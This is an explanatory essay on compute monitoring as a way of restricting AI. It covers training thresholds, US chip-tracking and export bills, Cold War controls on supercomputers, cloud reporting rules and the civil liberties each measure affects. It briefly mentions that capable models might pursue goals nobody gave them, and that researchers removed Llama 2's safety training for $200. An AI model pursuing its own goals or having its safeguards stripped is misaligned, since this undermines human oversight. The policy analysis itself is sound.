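# Monitoring Computing Power to Restrict AI: What It Costs in Freedom and How Citizens Weigh It

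## What compute monitoring is and which freedoms it touches

Compute monitoring is any arrangement by which an authority learns who holds the chips that AI systems run on, where those chips are, or what they are computing. Governments want this information so that they can detect and, if necessary, stop the development of AI systems they consider too dangerous. The mildest form requires AI companies to report their largest projects. The strictest form would serve an AI-restricted society, meaning one whose law caps AI training, bans some AI research and monitors computing power to enforce both. No such society exists. Some parts of this system are law, others are before the US Congress, and the complete version exists only as a draft treaty.

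### Chips, operations, training and inference

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its data well (the next word of a text, for instance). Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both consist of an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and "compute" is the usual word for the computing power that performs it.

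The unit for measuring compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. The similarly named FLOP per second measures how fast a computer performs those operations. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the FLOP that go into a training run to the distance a car has covered. FLOP per second would then be the car's speed.

An AI chip is a specialised processor that does this arithmetic fast, and data centres link thousands of them together. People usually compare stocks of different chips in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) assume that a training run reaches about 30% of that speed. At that rate, one H100 would need more than a thousand years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.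 A cluster of 20,000, the size of one that Amazon's cloud division had announced by 2024, would need about 20 days, and about 195 days for 10²⁶. Lawmakers have used both numbers as compute thresholds, the amounts of compute above which a legal duty or ban applies.

Training a leading model is the largest single AI computing job, but it is a minority of all AI computing. Amazon's cloud division has put inference, which means running trained models, at 90% of its workload. So a data center full of AI chips mostly answers users' requests, and anyone looking for training runs there has to distinguish them from inference.

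### Why regulators look to the chips

The danger is that a sufficiently capable model could help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks, or could pursue goals that nobody gave it. The most extreme risk Sastry and colleagues list is human disempowerment or extinction. The size of the risk is disputed, but by autumn 2026 some of the alarm came from inside the industry. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence (roughly, AI that outdoes people at most mental work), current employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One was a safety researcher at OpenAI. Another, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, said the present course would most likely end in an existential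 catastrophe. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were also asking for more government oversight, against President Trump's wishes, and according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, AI developers were publicly considering slowing their own work.

A company head may have commercial reasons to favor rules that smaller rivals cannot meet, so these statements are weak evidence that the danger is real. But they make it hard to dismiss the worry as an outsider's misunderstanding of the technology.

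Sastry and colleagues argue that punishing harmful use, as the law does with most products, comes too late for the worst harms from AI. Once a model exists, people can copy it, steal it, and run it on little hardware. They cite researchers who used $200 and one chip to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had released for anyone to download. If control has to start earlier, while a model is being developed, it has to act on one of the inputs: data, algorithms, skilled people or compute.

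Compute, they argue, is the easiest of the four to govern, and most later proposals start from this argument. It rests on four properties.

- **Detectability.** A leading training run needs tens of thousands of chips, a building that can cover several football fields, and as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. A determined state might hide one underground, at a price.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. An algorithm, once someone has published it, is out for good: the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed.
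- **Quantifiability.** An inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Nobody can count talent that way.
- **A concentrated supply chain.** One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. A rule that binds a few firms therefore reaches nearly every AI chip.

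Sastry and colleagues observe that privacy and the freedoms of association and thought rightly limit how far a state may govern talent. Monitoring chips looks attractive on grounds of liberty partly because the alternative is monitoring researchers. That advantage holds only as long as the rules apply to hardware alone, because a ban on certain research would again govern people.

The argument also depends on compute being a fair guide to danger. The evidence supports this on average, but less well in particular cases. The compute behind notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and a model's prediction error falls quite smoothly as training compute rises. Its specific abilities are less predictable. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and then the ability appeared rather suddenly at around 2×10²² FLOP. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins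 better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP, far below any threshold for general-purpose models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore treats a threshold as a filter for deciding which models need a closer look. Better training methods also keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires.

Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), who helped make the case for governing compute, warn in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and add that "some things are better ungoverned". Their first safeguard is to leave small-scale computing alone. This is feasible because AI chips are rare, with data-centre AI chips making up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. In a companion summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues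 note that several of the report's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and they call suspicion about this healthy.

### Four steps, from reporting to prohibition

Compute monitoring regimes can be roughly ordered by how much an authority learns and how much it forbids. Real bills do not follow this order step by step (one of those below goes almost directly to the strictest level), but the order helps in working out whom each measure affects.

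The lowest step is **reporting**, where the authority relies on what companies tell it. AI developers declare their largest training runs, and cloud companies, which rent out chips by the hour, declare large customers after checking their identity. Reporting is law for developers in the European Union, where the AI Act of 2024 attaches extra duties to models above 10²⁵ FLOP. In the US, an executive order of October 2023 required reporting at 10²⁶ FLOP until President Trump revoked it. A pending Senate bill, S. 2938, uses the same threshold to define an advanced AI system, according to a summary on CongressDocket.

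The next kind of monitoring is **tracking**, in which the authority learns who has the chips and where they are. The Chip Security Act, a US bill close to passing, would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips that go abroad. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by 4 December 2026 the House and Senate leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to attach it to the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century. The bill allows a choice of method, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations, and signals that a chip sends to confirm its location.

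Without waiting for the vote, Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to run software that can show US government auditors where its processors are. Controls on who may receive chips are older and already law, and a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November extends licensing to certain shipments for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. These measures target smuggling and China, so their progress is weak evidence of whether Congress would limit what Americans may train. A worldwide register of AI chips, which Sastry and colleagues sketch, remains a proposal.

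The third step, **inspection**, means finding out what the chips are computing. The committee text of the Chip Security Act, which Rehman quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows "periodic on-site audits or inventories", but those only check whether the chips are still where they should be. Inspection would use workload classification, which infers from limited signals whether a chip is training a model or running one, or logs that the hardware itself keeps. Sastry and colleagues hope for methods that reveal only whether the chips' use is compliant. A general duty on data centres to allow inspection is only a proposal. The Sanders and Casar bill comes close to such a duty, since its new federal department would monitor leading AI systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", but the sponsors' summary does not specify how.

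The strictest approach is **prohibition**, which also has a pending bill. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on advanced AI, generally meaning systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had safety rules in place. Only the pause depends on counting compute, since the permanent ban is based on what a system can do. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* lists the two versions as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, and both were in committee. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. Another House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt the construction of new data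 centres until Congress enacts safeguards. The broadest prohibition is a draft agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, which would cap training worldwide, limit private holdings of chips and forbid some research.

### Five freedoms, and the person each step reaches first

Compute monitoring puts five freedoms at risk: privacy, the freedom to own and use computers, due process, freedom from concentrated power, and the freedom to inquire and publish. It affects them at different points.

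The first freedom affected is **privacy**. A cloud company has to know who rents its AI chips and may have to report what they rent, even if a customer would rather not discuss her project. How much this matters depends almost entirely on the threshold for reporting. The revoked US order directed identity checks at foreign customers renting enough compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, which Sastry and colleagues estimated would cost at least $100 million. Their own inputs imply about that much for a model like GPT-4 and roughly $500 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. Ordinary customers don't spend that much, but they have reason to worry if the threshold is lowered or the records leak.

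**The freedom to own and use computers** is at stake for, say, a hobbyist who keeps a few second-hand AI chips in a spare room. Company reporting doesn't affect him. Tracking is the first step that can, because it follows a chip from owner to owner. The pending bill covers only chips that leave the United States, so it would affect a hobbyist in Lisbon before one in Ohio. A general register with a limit on holdings would affect both. His gaming computer is safer because the American export rules made exceptions for consumer chips. But Sastry and colleagues concede that nothing in principle stops someone from linking many gaming chips together to train a model, and a regulator who took that possibility seriously would have a motive to cover gaming chips too.

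**Due process** is the right to know an accusation and contest it before losing liberty or property. The example here is an accused firm, such as a small data-centre company abroad, and tracking is again the first step towards making it a suspect. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. A signal from the wrong place, or no signal at all, might be enough to raise suspicion, and the firm's own supplier would report it to the government.

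Prohibition carries much higher stakes. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, provides for up to 20 years in prison, forfeiture of assets and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A firm could argue for years about whether its model fits that definition, and a prison term is a severe penalty for something so open to dispute.

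**Freedom from concentrated power** is harder to assign to one person, because its loss affects everybody. The clearest case is a dissident who writes, translates and organises with AI services that run in other people's data centres. She neither owns nor rents AI chips, so monitoring reaches her through inspection. An authority that can see what a data centre computes may be able to find her work in it, and may come to use that power for purposes other than the one that justified it (function creep). Sastry and colleagues also describe chips that stop working when a regulator lets their digital licence lapse, and they list abuse of power among the risks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already dominate cloud computing outside China, so a regulator that watches them might limit their power, but it might equally gain power over everything they host. The outcome depends on courts, legislatures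 and the wording of the statute, which a dissident cannot count on to protect her.

**The freedom to inquire and publish** is formally the last to be restricted. Under reporting, tracking and inspection, a doctoral student who studies how AI safety training fails can still do her work, although the usual chilling effect may lead her to drop a lawful project because she knows that someone can see the job running. Prohibition is the first step that forbids the work itself. During the pause in the ban bill, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. She might want to repeat the $200 experiment on Llama 2 for her thesis, but on a plain reading she could not do so on any model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold counts the compute the model's original developer used, so the ban would apply however little her own experiment needed.

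## How governments monitored supercomputers during and after the Cold War

The closest precedent for compute monitoring is American export controls on supercomputers, which began during the Cold War and continued after it. In 1985, supercomputers were machines that could do more than 100 million arithmetic operations per second, and only American and Japanese companies made them. Scientists used them for weather forecasts and aerodynamics, but they could also help design nuclear weapons, hunt submarines and break codes. The United States therefore barred sales to the Soviet bloc and attached conditions to sales elsewhere.

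Supercomputers were fairly easy to track because there were so few. In August 1985 officials counted 109 American-made supercomputers in the world, excluding the Defense Department's own, according to the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a once-secret set of papers from a committee on technology transfer. Sixty-five were in the United States, only six of them at universities.

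### What a foreign buyer had to sign

The main instrument was the security safeguard plan, a signed promise about who would use the computer and for what. A standard version appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, from the Commerce Department office that licenses exports. That text dates from 2006 or later, so the conditions of the 1980s may have differed in detail. The buyer agreed to:

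- use the machine only for purposes the Bureau had approved, and never for nuclear explosives, missiles meant to carry weapons of mass destruction, or chemical and biological weapons plants;
- vet every user, and keep out nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria unless the US government gave permission;
- log all use and keep the logs for at least two years;
- have security staff inspect programs where necessary and remove any that broke the licence;
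- block remote use, resale and upgrades unless the Bureau allowed them;
- admit American officials at short notice to analyse the programs, read the logs and check the users.

Most commercial buyers only had to certify their compliance, although the government could ask for more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)* is written for an imaginary company in Atlantis that forecasts underwater weather, and it requires even this harmless customer to accept program inspections and visits.

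The plan also restricted "computational access", meaning the ability to create, load or run a program. Someone who only entered bank transactions into an approved program did not have such access, so the restriction spared most ordinary users. The distinction is roughly the same as that between using a finished AI model and being able to train a new one.

For the people who did write programs, the plan combined all four steps of compute monitoring in one contract. The buyer had to report security breaches, keep the machine in place, allow inspections and give up certain uses. The inspections were far more intrusive than the checks Sastry and colleagues hope for with AI chips, which would reveal only whether the user complied. An officer who reads a program sees the research itself, including unpublished methods.

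### The weather computer in New Delhi

India wanted at least two American supercomputers to predict the monsoon. The two governments were deadlocked over safeguards for a year before reaching a tentative agreement in December 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. In October 1987, the US government approved the $20 million sale of a single-processor Cray XMP-14. Until then, only Western allies and an Arabian oil company had been able to buy that model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

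The Cray supercomputer went to the national weather-forecasting centre in New Delhi, where it stayed under direct American security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's 1996 *Fray over Cray*. An American-appointed gatekeeper strictly monitored who came in and what they processed, according to Geospatial World. The Cray would have helped India's space agency, whose own mainframe needed 12 to 18 hours to process a single scene from an airborne radar. But the gatekeeper effectively ruled it out, so the agency looked at computers built in India instead.

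The Times of India reported in 1992 that aeronautical engineers had also been refused access for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Indian newspapers complained of American highhandedness, while Cray officials cited the same refusals as proof that the safeguards worked. Both views had some merit. The conditions were meant to keep missile engineers away. The space agency's case is harder to judge because radar images have many peaceful uses, but the agency also builds rockets, so a supervisor had reason to suspect anyone who worked there.

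A second Cray, built around 1990 for the Indian Institute of Science, never left the factory. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, found the $10 million machine still in Wisconsin, where staff used its insides to test replacement parts. The deal had fallen through despite an American proposal to station Cray representatives at the institute. Yet in 1994 IBM installed a supercomputer at the same institute under a Commerce Department licence, according to *Made in America?* by the Wisconsin Project, an advocacy group critical of such exports.

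### Soviet-bloc scholars on American campuses

The Pentagon saw little sense in refusing Moscow a supercomputer if Soviet scientists could use one in New Jersey. The question became urgent in early 1985, when the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much academic research, announced $200 million for supercomputer centres at four universities. Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses* recounts that the NSF's draft contracts barred researchers who were citizens of Warsaw Pact countries or China. The universities would have had to enforce the ban themselves.

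They refused to sign. NSF then replaced the ban with a promise to follow whatever national policy the government later adopted, and Cornell and Illinois objected even to that. Only San Diego accepted the Defense Department's suggested wording, according to the New York Times report *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers* (1985).

The universities objected partly on principle. The centres would do no classified work, and professors did not want to be policemen. Stanford had already cancelled a Soviet robotics expert's visit in 1982 rather than enforce the State Department's restrictions on him. Academics argued that the government could deny a visa to any visitor it thought dangerous. They also doubted that the threat was real. According to *Curb on Campus Computers* (Sanger, 1985), they believed that no Soviet scientist would risk revealing a key military project by running it on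 an American machine, and that he would never get enough computing time anyway.

Pentagon officials replied that peaceful research could have military value. Soviet scientists had privately asked American colleagues for supercomputer time to model the atmospheric disaster that might follow a nuclear war. Donald Goldstein, a Defense Department official, saw an "obvious spillover" from such a study to the effects of a nuclear explosion on an American target. His point is fair, but the same reasoning would justify restricting a good deal of climate science.

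The secret papers for the August 1985 meeting show that the case for a complete ban rested partly on diplomacy. Officials agreed that Soviet-bloc visitors were unlikely to do military work on American machines if they expected to be monitored, which suggests monitoring might have been enough. But the United States had persuaded Japan, the only other manufacturer, to bar the same nationals from the machines it sold abroad, and Japan had already refused about three dozen visas on these grounds. Officials warned that if Washington allowed supervised access at home, it could no longer insist on full restrictions abroad. They decided to open talks with the universities by proposing "no access". An international agreement on AI could put similar pressure on domestic law, since each government would have to show the others that it was at least as strict with its own laboratories.

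NSF looked for a way to avoid the ban. One of its officials, John Connolly, ran the names of 700 lead researchers through State Department computers and found two people the policy might exclude, both Czech. In September the agency's director, Erich Bloch, offered to monitor every user, including Americans, to avoid excluding a few foreigners. Under his offer, described in Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers*, the centres would give NSF lists of all their users, which intelligence agencies could see, and would record the use of each machine to the millisecond. Bloch added that "loyal American scientists" would be especially alert to a Soviet-bloc colleague who used too much time.

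The American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, opposed any government attempt to decide who could use unclassified academic facilities. Its council called the restriction "an unprecedented intrusion into institutional academic freedom". By February 1986, the government had "apparently won", according to the Los Angeles Times editorial *Big Brother Wins Another*, which sided with the universities. The editorial mentions stringent restrictions on Soviet-bloc scholars but does not give the terms.

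Connolly had reported that academics feared controls on supercomputers would lead to broader controls. Within months, the Pentagon was also trying to limit foreign access to computer databases, according to *U.S. Seeking to Limit Access of Soviets to Computer Data* (Schrage, 1986). After several years of government pressure over unclassified conferences, a few scientific societies had begun to close some sessions to foreigners from unfriendly countries, a sign of a chilling effect.

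Some American research centres have since begun routinely excluding people by nationality or affiliation. In 2007 NERSC, an Energy Department computing centre, refused access to nationals of five countries on a Commerce Department export list, and it counted permanent residents of the United States as foreign nationals. In October 2025 ACCESS (2025), a programme that shares research computers among American scientists, announced that updated NSF policy requires its users to have no association with certain listed states and organisations.

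### A threshold that ordinary computers overtook

Export law measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which is a speed, like FLOP per second, whereas the thresholds in AI laws count total operations. Exporting a computer above a certain speed required a licence, and the threshold depended on the destination. From January 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Johnson (2000), testifying to the Senate on behalf of Congress's audit office, explained that the 50 countries in tier 3, including India, China, Russia and Israel, had a lower threshold for military buyers than for civilian ones.

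| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 1993 | Definition of a supercomputer rises from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | Licensing threshold for most exports rises from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | Threshold for countries such as Russia and China set at 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | Threshold for countries such as China, India and Russia rises from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS |

The 2002 threshold was 95 times the 1996 threshold, and a single H100 is thousands of times faster than the 2002 limit. Officials raised the limits because commercial technology had made the old ones unenforceable. Around 1999, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that American companies were about to sell single chips faster than 2,000 MTOPS, and it classed any computer up to 6,500 MTOPS as "uncontrollable" because such machines were widely available. The national security agencies had also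 failed to find a definite speed at which a computer became useful for military work. In 2006, the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed.

In *Export Controls* (2000), the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) complained that the executive branch had not clearly stated which security interests it was protecting at each performance threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found the justification for raising the threshold to 190,000 inadequate too.

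In December 2000, GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective at keeping militarily useful computing power from countries of concern, because foreign countries had become better at linking slower computers into clusters. It also called MTOPS, the measure of computer performance used in the controls, "outdated and invalid". Rules based on the performance of a single machine don't account for the combined power of many, and the same problem arises with gaming chips.

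In the 1998 fiscal year, American companies exported 390 computers that the Commerce Department had to visit afterwards, but it had completed only 104 of the visits, or 27%, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. All 104 had favourable results. But in a visit it had not yet completed, the department found that two computers might have gone to a military user, according to GAO's *Export Controls*. Nearly two-thirds of the 286 unverified exports involved China. Visits could confirm where a computer was, but were less reliable for determining how it was being used. In the title of a 2004 report, the Government Accountability Office described such visits as providing "limited assurance" of proper use. The government did penalise companies it caught breaking export law. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 to 17 counts of violating it and paid an $8.5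 million fine, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998).

The controls probably worked better while the machines were rare. In 1985 Pentagon officials maintained that the Soviet Union had obtained none of the world's 125 or so supercomputers, and outside experts generally agreed. The audits did not measure whether this slowed any weapons programme.

### Few machines, and mostly foreign users

A government can post a gatekeeper beside the machines it worries about when there are only 109 in total, but it was already falling behind on single visits when there were a few hundred exports a year. AI chips are far more numerous, but thousands of them often sit in one building, so it is fairer to compare the number of supercomputers with the number of data centres. Even so, a modern data centre may serve a very large number of customers at once. The safeguard plans envisaged reading programs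 one by one, which nobody could do at that scale, and an inspector who tried would see far more private work than the gatekeeper in New Delhi did.

We can also learn little from these controls about what citizens will accept. Most of the people they shut out were foreigners, who had no vote in the United States. Physicists did protest on behalf of their Soviet-bloc colleagues, but most Americans had never used a supercomputer and lost nothing. That might have changed if Washington had kept the threshold at 195 MTOPS, because by the 1990s desktop computers could match the supercomputers of the previous decade. But Washington kept raising the threshold, so the controls did not affect ordinary offices and homes. The strictest AI proposals would lower their limits over time, which was never tried with supercomputers.

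## Reports to government by cloud companies and AI developers

Cloud companies know who uses the chips they rent out, much as an American-appointed gatekeeper kept track of who used the Cray in New Delhi. The simplest way for a government to get this information is to require the companies to report it. Such reports are harder to reconcile with privacy than AI developers' reports on their own models, because they describe customers, who do not write them and may never learn of them.

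### The cloud rule that the US proposed in 2024

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule for cloud companies. The rule's legal basis was a national emergency declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. The White House (2021) told Congress it was using emergency powers to take further steps against such attacks, and issued an order requiring the department to draft identity checks for cloud companies. President Biden invoked the same emergency in *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (White House, 2023), and his AI order added a duty to report AI training. Congress did not vote on either order.

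Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, explains how the reports would have worked. The duty would have begun when a cloud company knew that a foreign customer was using its service to train a large AI model. The company would not have had to look for such customers, but once it knew of one, it would have had to consider two questions about the model.

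The first criterion was technical and covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), as well as models with other technical features of concern. The second criterion was whether the model could help with malicious cyber activity. The draft's examples included attacks that overload a website, tricks that get people to reveal their passwords, and generating misinformation.

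The second question excludes very few models, because any model that writes fluently can write falsehoods. A publisher in São Paulo that trained a general model of this size for Portuguese readers would probably have met both conditions. The draft also left the Commerce Secretary to decide how to determine what a model could do.

The report would have disclosed to the department the training run's existence and the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, which can show roughly where the customer connects from. It would not have had to include the training data or the model. Any supplier knows most of these details about a business customer. For a foreign opposition group, though, the source of payment could be the most dangerous detail, since it may identify the group's funders.

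Identity checks also affect people who are never reported to the government. A cloud company cannot tell whether a customer is foreign without checking, so Americans would probably have to prove their identity too.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration said it would review which parts to keep. The revocation removed the legal basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks, which rest on an order Trump signed in 2021. Lu still calls the rule a draft in autumn 2025. In November 2026, the department cancelled a different Biden-era regulation, on the worldwide spread of AI chips, and its summary does not mention the cloud proposal. The proposal therefore appears to have stalled without a formal withdrawal. Because it was only a proposal, cloud companies never had to file these reports under it.

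### Developers who report on themselves

The EU's AI Act makes the developer responsible for reporting. Under Article 52, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The company must also report serious incidents, keep technical documentation that includes the compute used for training, and provide that documentation on request. The Commission publishes a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk, but officials must protect trade secrets.

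In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers above a compute threshold to do extra testing. A narrower law, Senate Bill 53, followed in 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger to life, they must tell an authority within 24 hours.

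Federal law may go further. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would override only state laws that are less strict.

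These duties have a modest effect on civil liberties because they fall on a few companies that have lawyers and report on their own work. The companies may lose some commercial secrecy, but neither the European nor the Californian law makes them routinely report who their users are. However, the authority depends on the developer's honesty. The cloud rule would have reduced that dependence by requiring a second company, with less reason to hide the project, to report it too.

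### The 2026 rules on renting chips abroad

By late 2026, the American government was again asking about cloud customers, this time mainly to keep computing power from China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

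The department first responded with warnings and conditions. In May 2025 it told suppliers to treat the training of AI models for Chinese companies as a possible sign of weapons or military-intelligence work, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In January 2026 it began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) reports that sellers had to meet requirements including identity checks and safeguards against remote use.

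The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule in force since 19 November, targets the rental route itself. It calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, following a presidential order, but covers the same AI chips as before. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to get a licence to continue.

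The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity. That is about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats. At the 30% efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assume, 750 H100s would take about 17 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule applies to customers much smaller than the leading AI developers. The rule also counts the capacity a customer can use, even if the customer trains no models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. The cancelled Biden-era regulation would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

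Most of the information collected under this rule goes into company files first. An exporter should obtain and keep records of the data centre's identity checks, including whether its customers have Chinese or other restricted owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may even need to find out who their customers' customers are and how they use the chips. If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the government presumes that the exporter knew of a violation. So a German company that rents chips in Singapore may have to disclose its owners to show that it is not Chinese. If its cloud provider keeps that information private, the provider may have trouble buying chips.

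Exporters send some information directly to the department. Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because the government thinks the chips might be diverted. American-owned recipients are exempt, but only if the supplier files a monthly report that lists the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, and the product, quantity, computing power and date. Data centres that provide the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, are also exempt, but only if the exporter reports the arrangement to the department, which then learns what the chips are for.

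Malaysia's trade minister also said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Two governments could therefore take an interest in a customer in Kuala Lumpur, who can vote in elections for only one of them.

It is unclear whether the department had the authority to impose all of this. It had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which, as WilmerHale observes, would have been unnecessary if the department already had the power. The department now argues that its 2023 rules already barred much of this business. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the department's claims about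 past deals contestable. This matters for due process because a data centre operator that relied on the old advice may now learn that the government thinks it broke the law.

The US House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on 12 January 2026. The bill would settle much of the question of authority. It went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were separately trying to add a permanent ban on remote access from China to the defence bill.

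The House bill does not itself require reports. It would let the Commerce Department regulate "remote access" that the Secretary finds could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Remote access means a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. The definition includes negligent access, but the bill does not lower the standard of proof for criminal intent. The department would have to inform two congressional committees of planned regulations, in secret if necessary, but would not need their approval.

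The bill is broader than the November rule in two ways. It applies to any foreign person, so the department could regulate a student in Lisbon as well as a Chinese company. It also applies wherever the chips are, so a foreigner who uses a data centre in Virginia would count as having remote access. That could bring back identity checks for everybody who rents chips in the United States.

### Where Lu draws the constitutional line

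Lu asks how much of this reporting the US Constitution would allow. She distinguishes objective figures that a cloud company already has, such as how much compute a customer used, from the content of the customer's work. Her conclusions are predictions, because courts have not yet settled these questions for cloud computing.

| What the law requires from the cloud company | Fourth Amendment (searches) | First Amendment (speech) |
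|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details and IP address | Probably no protection | Probably allowed |
| How much compute a customer used, and when | Probably no protection | Probably allowed |
| An opinion on whether a model could be misused | Depends on how closely the company must look | Courts may apply a stricter test |
| Encrypted data or models | Probably protected | Forcing the company to write decryption tools is probably unconstitutional |

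#### When a cloud company acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If Amazon looks through a customer's files for its own reasons and tells the police what it found, it hasn't violated the customer's constitutional rights. But if Amazon searches mainly to help the government, it becomes the government's agent and has to follow the Fourth Amendment too.

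The Supreme Court has not given a clear test for when a company's search counts as a government search, and the appeals courts use different ones. Some ask whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government. Others ask, among other things, whether the government compelled the search.

The closest precedents involve images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them, but does not require them to search for any. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it compared users' files with known images, because no law required it to. In another case, Facebook only had to state that it had an independent business purpose.

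By this reasoning, Lu thinks the 2024 draft would not have turned cloud companies into government agents, because it required them to report only what they knew. But a company could then avoid reporting by knowing as little as possible. A law that ordered companies to inspect their customers' training data would close that gap, but it would make it hard to claim that the companies were searching for their own purposes. There is no public sign that the big cloud companies look at the details of the models their customers train. The government could reply that the companies have their own reason to check, because their terms already forbid illegal uses.

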